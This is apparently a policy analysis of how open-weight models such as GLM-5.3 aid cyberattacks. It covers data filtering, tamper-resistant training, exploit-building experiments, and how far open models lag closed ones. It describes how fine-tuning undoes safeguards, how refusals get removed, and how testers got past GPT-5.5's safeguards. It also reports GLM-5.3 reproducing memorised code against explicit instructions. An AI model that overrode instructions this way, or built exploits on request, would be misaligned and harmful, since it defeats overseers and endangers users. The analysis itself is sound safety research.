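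The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to judge the documents containing them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

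The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed decline in unrelated abilities. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered-out subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

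This is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the attack expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens would therefore take about 12 billion billion operations, which one advanced AI chip can do in roughly ten hours. At $5 an hour, the price assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the computing would cost about $50. A model a hundred times larger would cost about a hundred times as much to train on the same text. An attacker may find it harder to recognise relevant text and collect enough of it. As with refusals, though, one group could do this work and publish the result.

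Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. A filtered model hasn't learned certain facts, but it can still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool.

An expert who knows which documents to give the model loses little from the filtering, but a novice may not know what to look for. Filtering therefore does more to limit wider access than to limit amplification. It hinders novices less if the model can search the internet by itself and the missing documents are still online.

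Results from other models are less consistent. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They find such differences hard to explain because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. They think existing research suggests that filtering works better for a whole field of science or engineering than for a narrow scientific topic or simple tendencies such as producing toxic text.

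Biology models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, offer further evidence for and against filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at those involving other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because open models keep growing.

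*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers had excluded some dangerous data from its training data. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use the model's internal calculations to predict the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus would be. These predictions were about as good as those made with a model trained on unfiltered data. An ability missing from a model's ordinary answers may therefore still be recoverable from its internal calculations.

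Filtering creates problems for the developer too. The method in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A filter has to work across many languages and recognise text that is harmful only in certain contexts. If it misses too much, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. It's unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering.

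### Training a model to resist tampering

Many developers would prefer a safeguard they can add to a model they already have. One candidate is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The developer rewards good performance on ordinary tasks and poor performance on dangerous ones. But a model can perform badly on a dangerous task while still retaining most of the knowledge it needs, and a little fine-tuning then brings the ability back. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that attackers could reverse such techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

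Tamper-resistant training tries to deal with this by including the attacker in the training. At each round, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how well the altered model does, and adjusts the original weights to make that attack less successful. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights that give the lowest value of:

Error on ordinary tasks − k × error on dangerous tasks after simulated tampering

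The number k is how much ordinary performance the developer would give up for resistance to tampering. The formula would describe simple unlearning if it didn't include the words "after simulated tampering".

Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has four answers to each question, so guessing gives a score of 25%. Model A scores 25% at first and 60% after an attacker fine-tunes it. Model B scores 30% at first and 35% after the same fine-tuning. B is much safer to release, although a developer who looked only at the first scores would prefer A.

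Developers using this method can simulate only some attacks. A model may learn to resist those but still fail against a longer attack or one that uses different data, so independent testing is essential. *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. It found that current defences from the alignment stage, when developers shape a model's behaviour after pretraining, were largely unsuccessful.

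The earlier optimism may have come partly from how researchers tested their own methods. *TamperBench* found that studies used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. Lessons from one model family also may not apply to another, since post-training had opposite effects on the resistance of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

A more promising approach is to work against dangerous knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) started with filtered data and repeatedly interrupted ordinary training to push the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much medical text a model needed to predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as much text as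 one protected by filtering alone.

Larger models also had a better trade-off between this resistance and performance on the material they were supposed to keep, although a model with 1 billion weights is tiny compared with GLM-5.3. The result also does not carry over directly to the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*. If it did, a twentyfold increase would raise the computing cost from about $50 to about $1,000, which many criminal groups could easily afford. Finding 20 times as much suitable text might be harder.

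Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful modification sufficiently difficult. Even if they succeed, a model that resists retraining may still be able to use dangerous information that someone gives it. Developers would have to test for both problems before relying on either filtering or tamper resistance.

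### Whether filtering could work for cyber skills

Filtering is most attractive when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few customers need it. Cyber skills, however, overlap with ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a security flaw usually has to understand how someone could exploit it. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* observes that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work, so a developer that weakened it would harm its own product. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

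A model may also acquire attack skills without training on much material about attacks. According to Digital Watch, UK AISI has raised the possibility that these skills are a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. If so, a developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that can attack software.

Exploit development also depends heavily on information that a user can supply. ExploitBench, the source of CAISI's 10 tasks, gives the model a program with a known flaw and the fix for that flaw, so the model doesn't have to remember either from its training. Attackers can often obtain the same material because open-source projects publish their fixes. Filtering would have to remove the skill of working out an attack from this material, and that skill is much closer to general programming ability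 than a list of facts is.

A filter on training data also cannot take account of the user's purpose. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's protections were meant to distinguish harmful activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. The technical work is often the same, and the difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. A company that runs a closed model can at least check who its customers are, although a dishonest customer may lie about having permission. Downloaded weights contain nothing that can carry out such a check.

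Developers have some choice about how far they push a model's cyber skills. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so at least part of its ability was deliberate. A developer could leave out such practice before an open release, though the model would then be less useful to defenders. Attackers could still provide the practice themselves, but they would have to build suitable exercises and pay for the training, which would probably take more work than removing refusals.

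## How open models help with cyberattacks

Someone who breaks into a company's computers for money usually has to find a flaw in the software, build an exploit, deliver it to the victim, move through the network to something valuable, and turn that into profit. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a software flaw to do something the system should forbid. In tests, recent open models have made it much cheaper to find flaws and build exploits, and they can sometimes move through a simulated network. These tests mostly leave out delivery and profit.

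### Which stages have become cheaper

Security researchers have long searched for flaws with automated tools, such as programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Language models can also read the code and work out where it might fail, but they produce many false leads. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the team behind CyberGym, a widely used security test, collected 759 crashes, sorted through them by hand, and found only nine previously unknown flaws. A novice might not be able to identify those flaws among the other crashes.

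Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* says that a shortage of skilled people used to limit exploit building more than any other stage. Few people are good at reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to work out how it functions. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave only to selected users, did much of this work by itself. It built eight working exploits from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. It also built eight series of linked exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each of which gave a limited user account full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the model had to work from the finished program.

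Anthropic notes that attackers also spend time and resources on finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection. A model can write an email that lures an employee to a malicious web page, but an attacker still has to choose the company and get the email past its filters.

There is some evidence that open models can move through networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in simulated attacks. In the attacks it completed, the model started from one compromised application, reached services inside the network, coordinated work across several machines and extracted the data it was told to get.

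Criminals depend on other people to profit from cyberattacks. They sell access to networks through brokers, trade tools in underground markets and need ways to move money. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of this economy, and that privately run AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. This forecast is more plausible for technical work than for laundering a ransom.

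Making an exploit easier to build helps an attacker more if that stage was what held them back. In the earlier example of a five-step attack with an 80% chance of success at each step, making one step certain raised the overall chance only from 33% to 41%. If the attacker instead has a 10% chance of building the exploit and an 80% chance at each other step, making the exploit certain raises the overall chance from about 4% to 41%.

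### Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment

A security fix often becomes public before it reaches users, leaving a period called the patch gap. The fix shows which code was faulty, so a skilled attacker can use it to find the flaw and attack people who do not have the update yet. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment on whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, along with a few simple tools and the public information available up to that version's release day. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, adds security fixes to the browser's public source code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements so that they do not stand out. Epoch AI told the model to look for fixes that had not yet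 reached the current version. The model then worked without help, identifying which changes concerned security and choosing which flaws to use.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the login cookies that keep someone signed in to a website. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest took 12.

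Epoch AI's total spending was much higher. It spent more than $100,000 on computing to target Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of this, since real attackers don't need to keep their experiments offline, but would still have to pay for early mistakes.

The public fixes did not always reveal enough to complete an attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a flaw revealed by an upcoming fix to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. Every attack on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in each attempt. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could find an unpublished flaw and combine it with one revealed by a fix.

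Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether such attacks would still work.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, the failures mean that $1,000 is the price of a successful attack on certain versions of Firefox, not on browsers in general.

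Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including its developer, Z.ai, and none refused or blocked the work. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Companies that host open models can monitor their use, but in this case a criminal would not have needed to download the weights to avoid being stopped.

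### Existing attackers or new ones?

The experiment is strong evidence of amplification. Attackers already knew how to exploit the patch gap, but Ament and colleagues say that few could do it because it took a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. A group that already knows how to attract victims and sell stolen passwords can now get the exploit it lacks for about $1,000. It could also afford to attack one version after another instead of saving its effort for an especially valuable target.

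The evidence that open models let more people carry out cyberattacks is only partial. Epoch AI designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, and the model received little guidance. But experts wrote the instructions, built the environment and spent many times the cost of a single attack before they had a reliable method. They also knew what a working exploit should look like. A beginner might have chosen the wrong target or run out of money. An uplift study of actual beginners with a limited budget would test this directly.

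A beginner might not have to repeat the experts' work, though, just as nobody has to remove a model's refusals when someone else has already done it. One skilled group could package its method and sell it. The buyer would then need only money and a way to bring people to the web page.

GLM-5.3 was not the first model with this ability, so an assessor should not attribute all of it to the open release. Mythos Preview had already turned Firefox fixes into exploits, and Anthropic found that its publicly available models could build some too with their safeguards off. But the release of GLM-5.3 removed two obstacles: most attackers could not get Mythos Preview, and ordinary customers cannot turn off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

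### What other tests of GLM-5.3 measure

Other organisations have tested GLM-5.3 on standard benchmarks, and their results range from ahead of leading American models to far behind them. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted as success and which models they compared it with.

Z.ai published one of the most favourable results for open models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI). Both closed models beat it on ExploitBench. Axios describes CyberGym as a test of how well models find known flaws, whereas ExploitBench tests whether they can develop exploits for real ones.

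CyberGym may also have become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI found this problem in early comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, which hid that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Anthropic likewise found that no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview until researchers produced ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

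ExploitBench consists of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. A grading program runs each exploit the model submits and records how much control the exploit gains. Each task is worth up to 16 points, and a model earns all 16 if its exploit can run any code the attacker chooses.

Japan's AI Safety Institute used this test on GLM-5.3 and at first got a misleading result, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. When the institute examined the records, it found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34.

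| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The institute reran only the two GLM models with the new settings, so the table may be unfair to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is more certain, since both GLM models had the same settings. On 2 October, four weeks before publishing the new results, the institute reported that advanced exploit development had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2.

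Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each. This is far below the $1,000 that Epoch AI spent on each Firefox attack, but the ExploitBench tasks were far easier. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without protections such as the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. The flaws were already known, so GLM-5.3's training data might have included published exploits for them.

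CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points on ExploitBench. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70. According to 日本時事新聞, CAISI let the model try each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one attempt. CAISI's method is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can try again. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems.

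In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 developed a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, AsiaOne reports. GLM-5.3's average score in the Japanese test was much higher, at 52% of the available points, but that score includes partial progress. It achieved full control of the code on only seven of the 41 tasks, or 17%. Partial progress may be of no use to a criminal without the skill to finish the exploit, but an expert could build on it. The average score is therefore more relevant to the amplification of experts' abilities, and the share of complete exploits to wider access for less skilled attackers.

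Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that were closer to a whole intrusion. They drew on real incidents and required the model to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but these were not identical to the ones GLM-5.3 was given.

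GLM-5.3 thus seems almost equal to the best closed models in Anthropic's comparison and far behind in Irregular's. Long attacks are harder because one mistake can ruin the rest of the work. The comparisons also used different closed models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3, while GPT-6 Astra was much newer, so an open model can be close to the spring's leading model and still far behind the autumn's.

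Some tests probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds new flaws. In another part of Irregular's study, testers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find an inserted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this does not work for a flaw that was already in the original. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it.

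The second Firefox flaw is better evidence, because nobody had published it and Epoch AI had not planted it. The Japanese institute's first result shows that tests can also understate a model's ability. If the institute had not checked the records, it would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. Attackers can change an open model's tools and instructions as often as they like, so a poor result under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks the ability.

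### What defenders gain

Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the affected software included operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Axios reports that Z.ai classified more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high in severity, and that some were in the Linux kernel. The oldest flaw dated from 1981 and the average age was 26.6 years, according to Antipov's *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

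Any attacker could have found these flaws during those decades, and each repair removes that opportunity for all attackers. Z.ai found 2,436 flaws, but the public becomes safer only when developers fix them and users install the fixes.

Closed models can do this work too. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used the model to look for ways an attacker could escape the browser's sandbox. Such flaws are hard to find by feeding a program random input, and AI analysis covered this part of the browser much more thoroughly than random testing did. Some of the model's attempts failed because Mozilla had already strengthened the design.

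Mozilla published that account in May. In October GLM-5.3 still found an important unpublished flaw, so even a well-funded developer with early access to a powerful closed model had not found them all. Mozilla may have introduced this flaw after its earlier search. Because browsers change constantly, defenders will have to keep searching.

Open weights mainly change which defenders can do this work. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. A volunteer in a country that an American company does not serve can download GLM-5.3, and a bank can use it to check confidential code on its own machines.

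An open model can also be useful when safeguards block a closed one from helping. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into this problem with leading American models while investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Some of the other benefits do not depend on open weights. For example, Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects on behalf of their maintainers, which a company with a closed model could also do.

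### Why more discovery can favour either side

A flaw harms users if an attacker exploits it before a fix reaches them. When models make flaws easier to find, the advantage goes to whoever can act on them sooner.

Defenders have some good reasons to expect to find flaws before attackers do. They can run a model on their code before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen it. If models find old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, fewer will be left to exploit. The second Firefox flaw also suggests that a model may find the same weakness repeatedly. Criminals using GLM-5.3 would probably have found that flaw too, but Mozilla could have found it first by running the same model.

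After finding a flaw, defenders still have to confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and get it to users. Z.ai's discoveries average about nine per project. A browser company can deal with nine reports in a week, but a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings may need months, especially if dozens of false reports arrive with them. An attacker needs only enough flaws to make one attack work.

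Ament and colleagues observe that programmes like Glasswing lead to more public fixes, and that these fixes show attackers where to look. Publishing a fix for a flaw that no attacker knew about may therefore make users less safe until they receive the update.

Faster exploit development affects users differently depending on how long fixes take to reach them. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that attackers once needed 30 days to turn a public fix into an exploit and now need two. Fixes reach browser users in a week, phone users in a month and home router users in three months.

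| | Browser | Phone | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the fix reaches users | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Days of exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Days of exposure if an exploit takes 2 days | 5 | 28 | 88 |

Browser and phone users were safe from this kind of attack before, because the update arrived before the exploit did. Now browser users are exposed for five days and phone users for four weeks. Router users were already exposed for two months, and are now exposed for four weeks longer. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which helps, but in this example a browser would have to deliver its fixes within two days to keep its users as safe as before.

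KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers were particularly worried about phones and routers, where updates often take weeks or months. Some equipment is updated even more slowly. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices such as old security cameras, door controls and building heating systems. Their owners often do not know what they have installed, and seldom update it. Attackers have unlimited time to exploit a device that never receives a fix, so the danger is that open models will let many more people build the exploit.

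Mythos Preview identified flaws in Windows without its source code, so developers cannot rely on keeping their code private for protection. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do the same, but it expects the threat to grow as those models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for flaws, assuming that defenders would keep their advantage in tools and invest in using them. That assumption still seems reasonable for the makers of major browsers, which have early access to strong models, full-time security staff and a fast way to update their users. It is much less convincing for volunteer projects and neglected devices. Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment could not have settled that question, because it measured the cost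 of attacking one browser but not how many flaws defenders had fixed with the same kind of model.

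## How soon open models match closed ones

Makers of major browsers can use a strong closed model to look for flaws in their code before criminals can download a model that is as good. The length of this head start depends largely on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For cyber skills, most estimates from 2026 put this lag at four to seven months.

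### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models released at different times can be compared. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the index to measure the lag on each day of the first five months of 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

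This result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6's plausible range ran from 148 to 159, so the two models might count as level. If an open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

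The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months over a period of almost three years. The rise to four months may therefore reflect the choice of period as much as a real change. Comparisons over long periods are difficult in any case. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks for all historical models, because each benchmark is a product of its era. An old test may be too easy to separate recent models, and a new one too hard to separate old ones.

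Both of Epoch AI's averages are probably too low. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90%, while on a private CAISI test they scored 42% and 80%. Part of the wider gap may come from the private test being harder, which leaves the best models more room to pull ahead.

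The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then drops at once. An open model that is four months behind at release will be six months behind two months later if no other open model has overtaken it. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth, but an estimate made on the day of a release does not.

### What a gap in ability means

Defenders cannot tell from a lag in months how much less an open model can do. CAISI uses a scale that translates more directly into chances of success. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use a whole class's results to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

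The scale works with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

New odds = old odds × 10^(points gained ÷ 400)

Suppose a model completes a certain task 20% of the time. Its odds of success are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. A model 200 points higher has odds about 3.16 times as high (the square root of ten), or 0.79, which is about a 44% chance of success. The same 200 points would raise a 1% chance to about 3%, and a 90% chance to about 97%.

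The gap matters more in a long attack. If an attack has five independent steps and a model has a 20% chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 0.03% of the time. With a 44% chance at each step, the attack succeeds about 1.7% of the time, more than fifty times as often.

On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI's results therefore imply a lag of about six months in general ability and four in cyber skills. But a model can be weaker on some tasks than its overall score suggests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. The gap was narrower on a collection of hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 solved 39% and Mythos Preview solved 66%.

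### The lag in cyber skills

The most detailed public comparison is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and finding flaws. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

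At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines in a corporate network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain such a long plan.

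Together, these results gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The institute treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how a real attack would go.

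The models differed more in price than the lag suggests. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs would help with a step the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete. For a criminal with many poorly defended targets, a cheap model several months behind may be more useful than the best one, which favours amplification.

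Epoch AI also has a version of its index for cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They conclude that the best open model in October was roughly where closed models had been six or seven months earlier, but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Lyptus Research measured models' ability by how long the tasks they could complete would take a person. The Decoder reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model that far behind can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

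### Why the estimates differ

| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average since 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, average for early 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| GLM-5.2 on the 400-point scale, general ability | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 on the 400-point scale, cyber skills | July 2026 | about 4 months |
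| Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting from different dates. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, about seven weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Counting back from the release in late August puts GLM-5.3 roughly four to six months behind GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which is close to the range UK AISI found by comparing release dates.

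The lag also varies with the skill. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 made the kind of progress on Irregular's multistage attacks that Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, a model about eight months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test that requires models to reason about photographs. The lag in the skill an attacker needs can be much longer than an average over many subjects.

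Token limits can make the gap look smaller than it is, because a stronger model may still be making progress when its tokens run out. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. UK AISI checked for this effect on its short tasks by allowing up to 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models. On its simulated networks, however, performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

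Other testing choices make open models look further behind than they are. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability because of this. Attackers can spend months on such tuning. CAISI turned off the developers' filters on the American models but left every model's trained refusals in place. This could lower the scores of open models, which an attacker would first modify to remove those refusals. The effect on GLM-5.2 was probably small, because it refused none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

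The lag between open and closed models can shorten even as the gap in ability grows. Yellow reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At the slower pace, an eight-month lag would mean that the best closed models could complete tasks twice as long as open models could. At the faster pace, a lag of 5.5 months would mean tasks about 2.3 times as long. The shorter lag would still hurt defenders, because they would have less time to prepare before open models reached the abilities closed models already had.

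People with ordinary computers wait longer than those who can rent data-centre hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. The lag of four to seven months is a better guide to when organised groups can run a model privately than to when a novice can run one at home.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected users. According to Fasano and colleagues, the company expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities and wanted to give defenders a head start. It provided that head start through Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 flaws.

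Mythos Preview's advantage over other closed models was brief. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, according to Yellow. The public could use GPT-5.5 only with safeguards, but UK AISI's testers found a way around them, so an attacker with the same skill might not have needed to wait for an open model.

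Governments knew the interval could be short. In June, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

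Tests in July suggested that defenders still had some time. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that UK AISI and CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, but the most capable models did so in 20 on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI.

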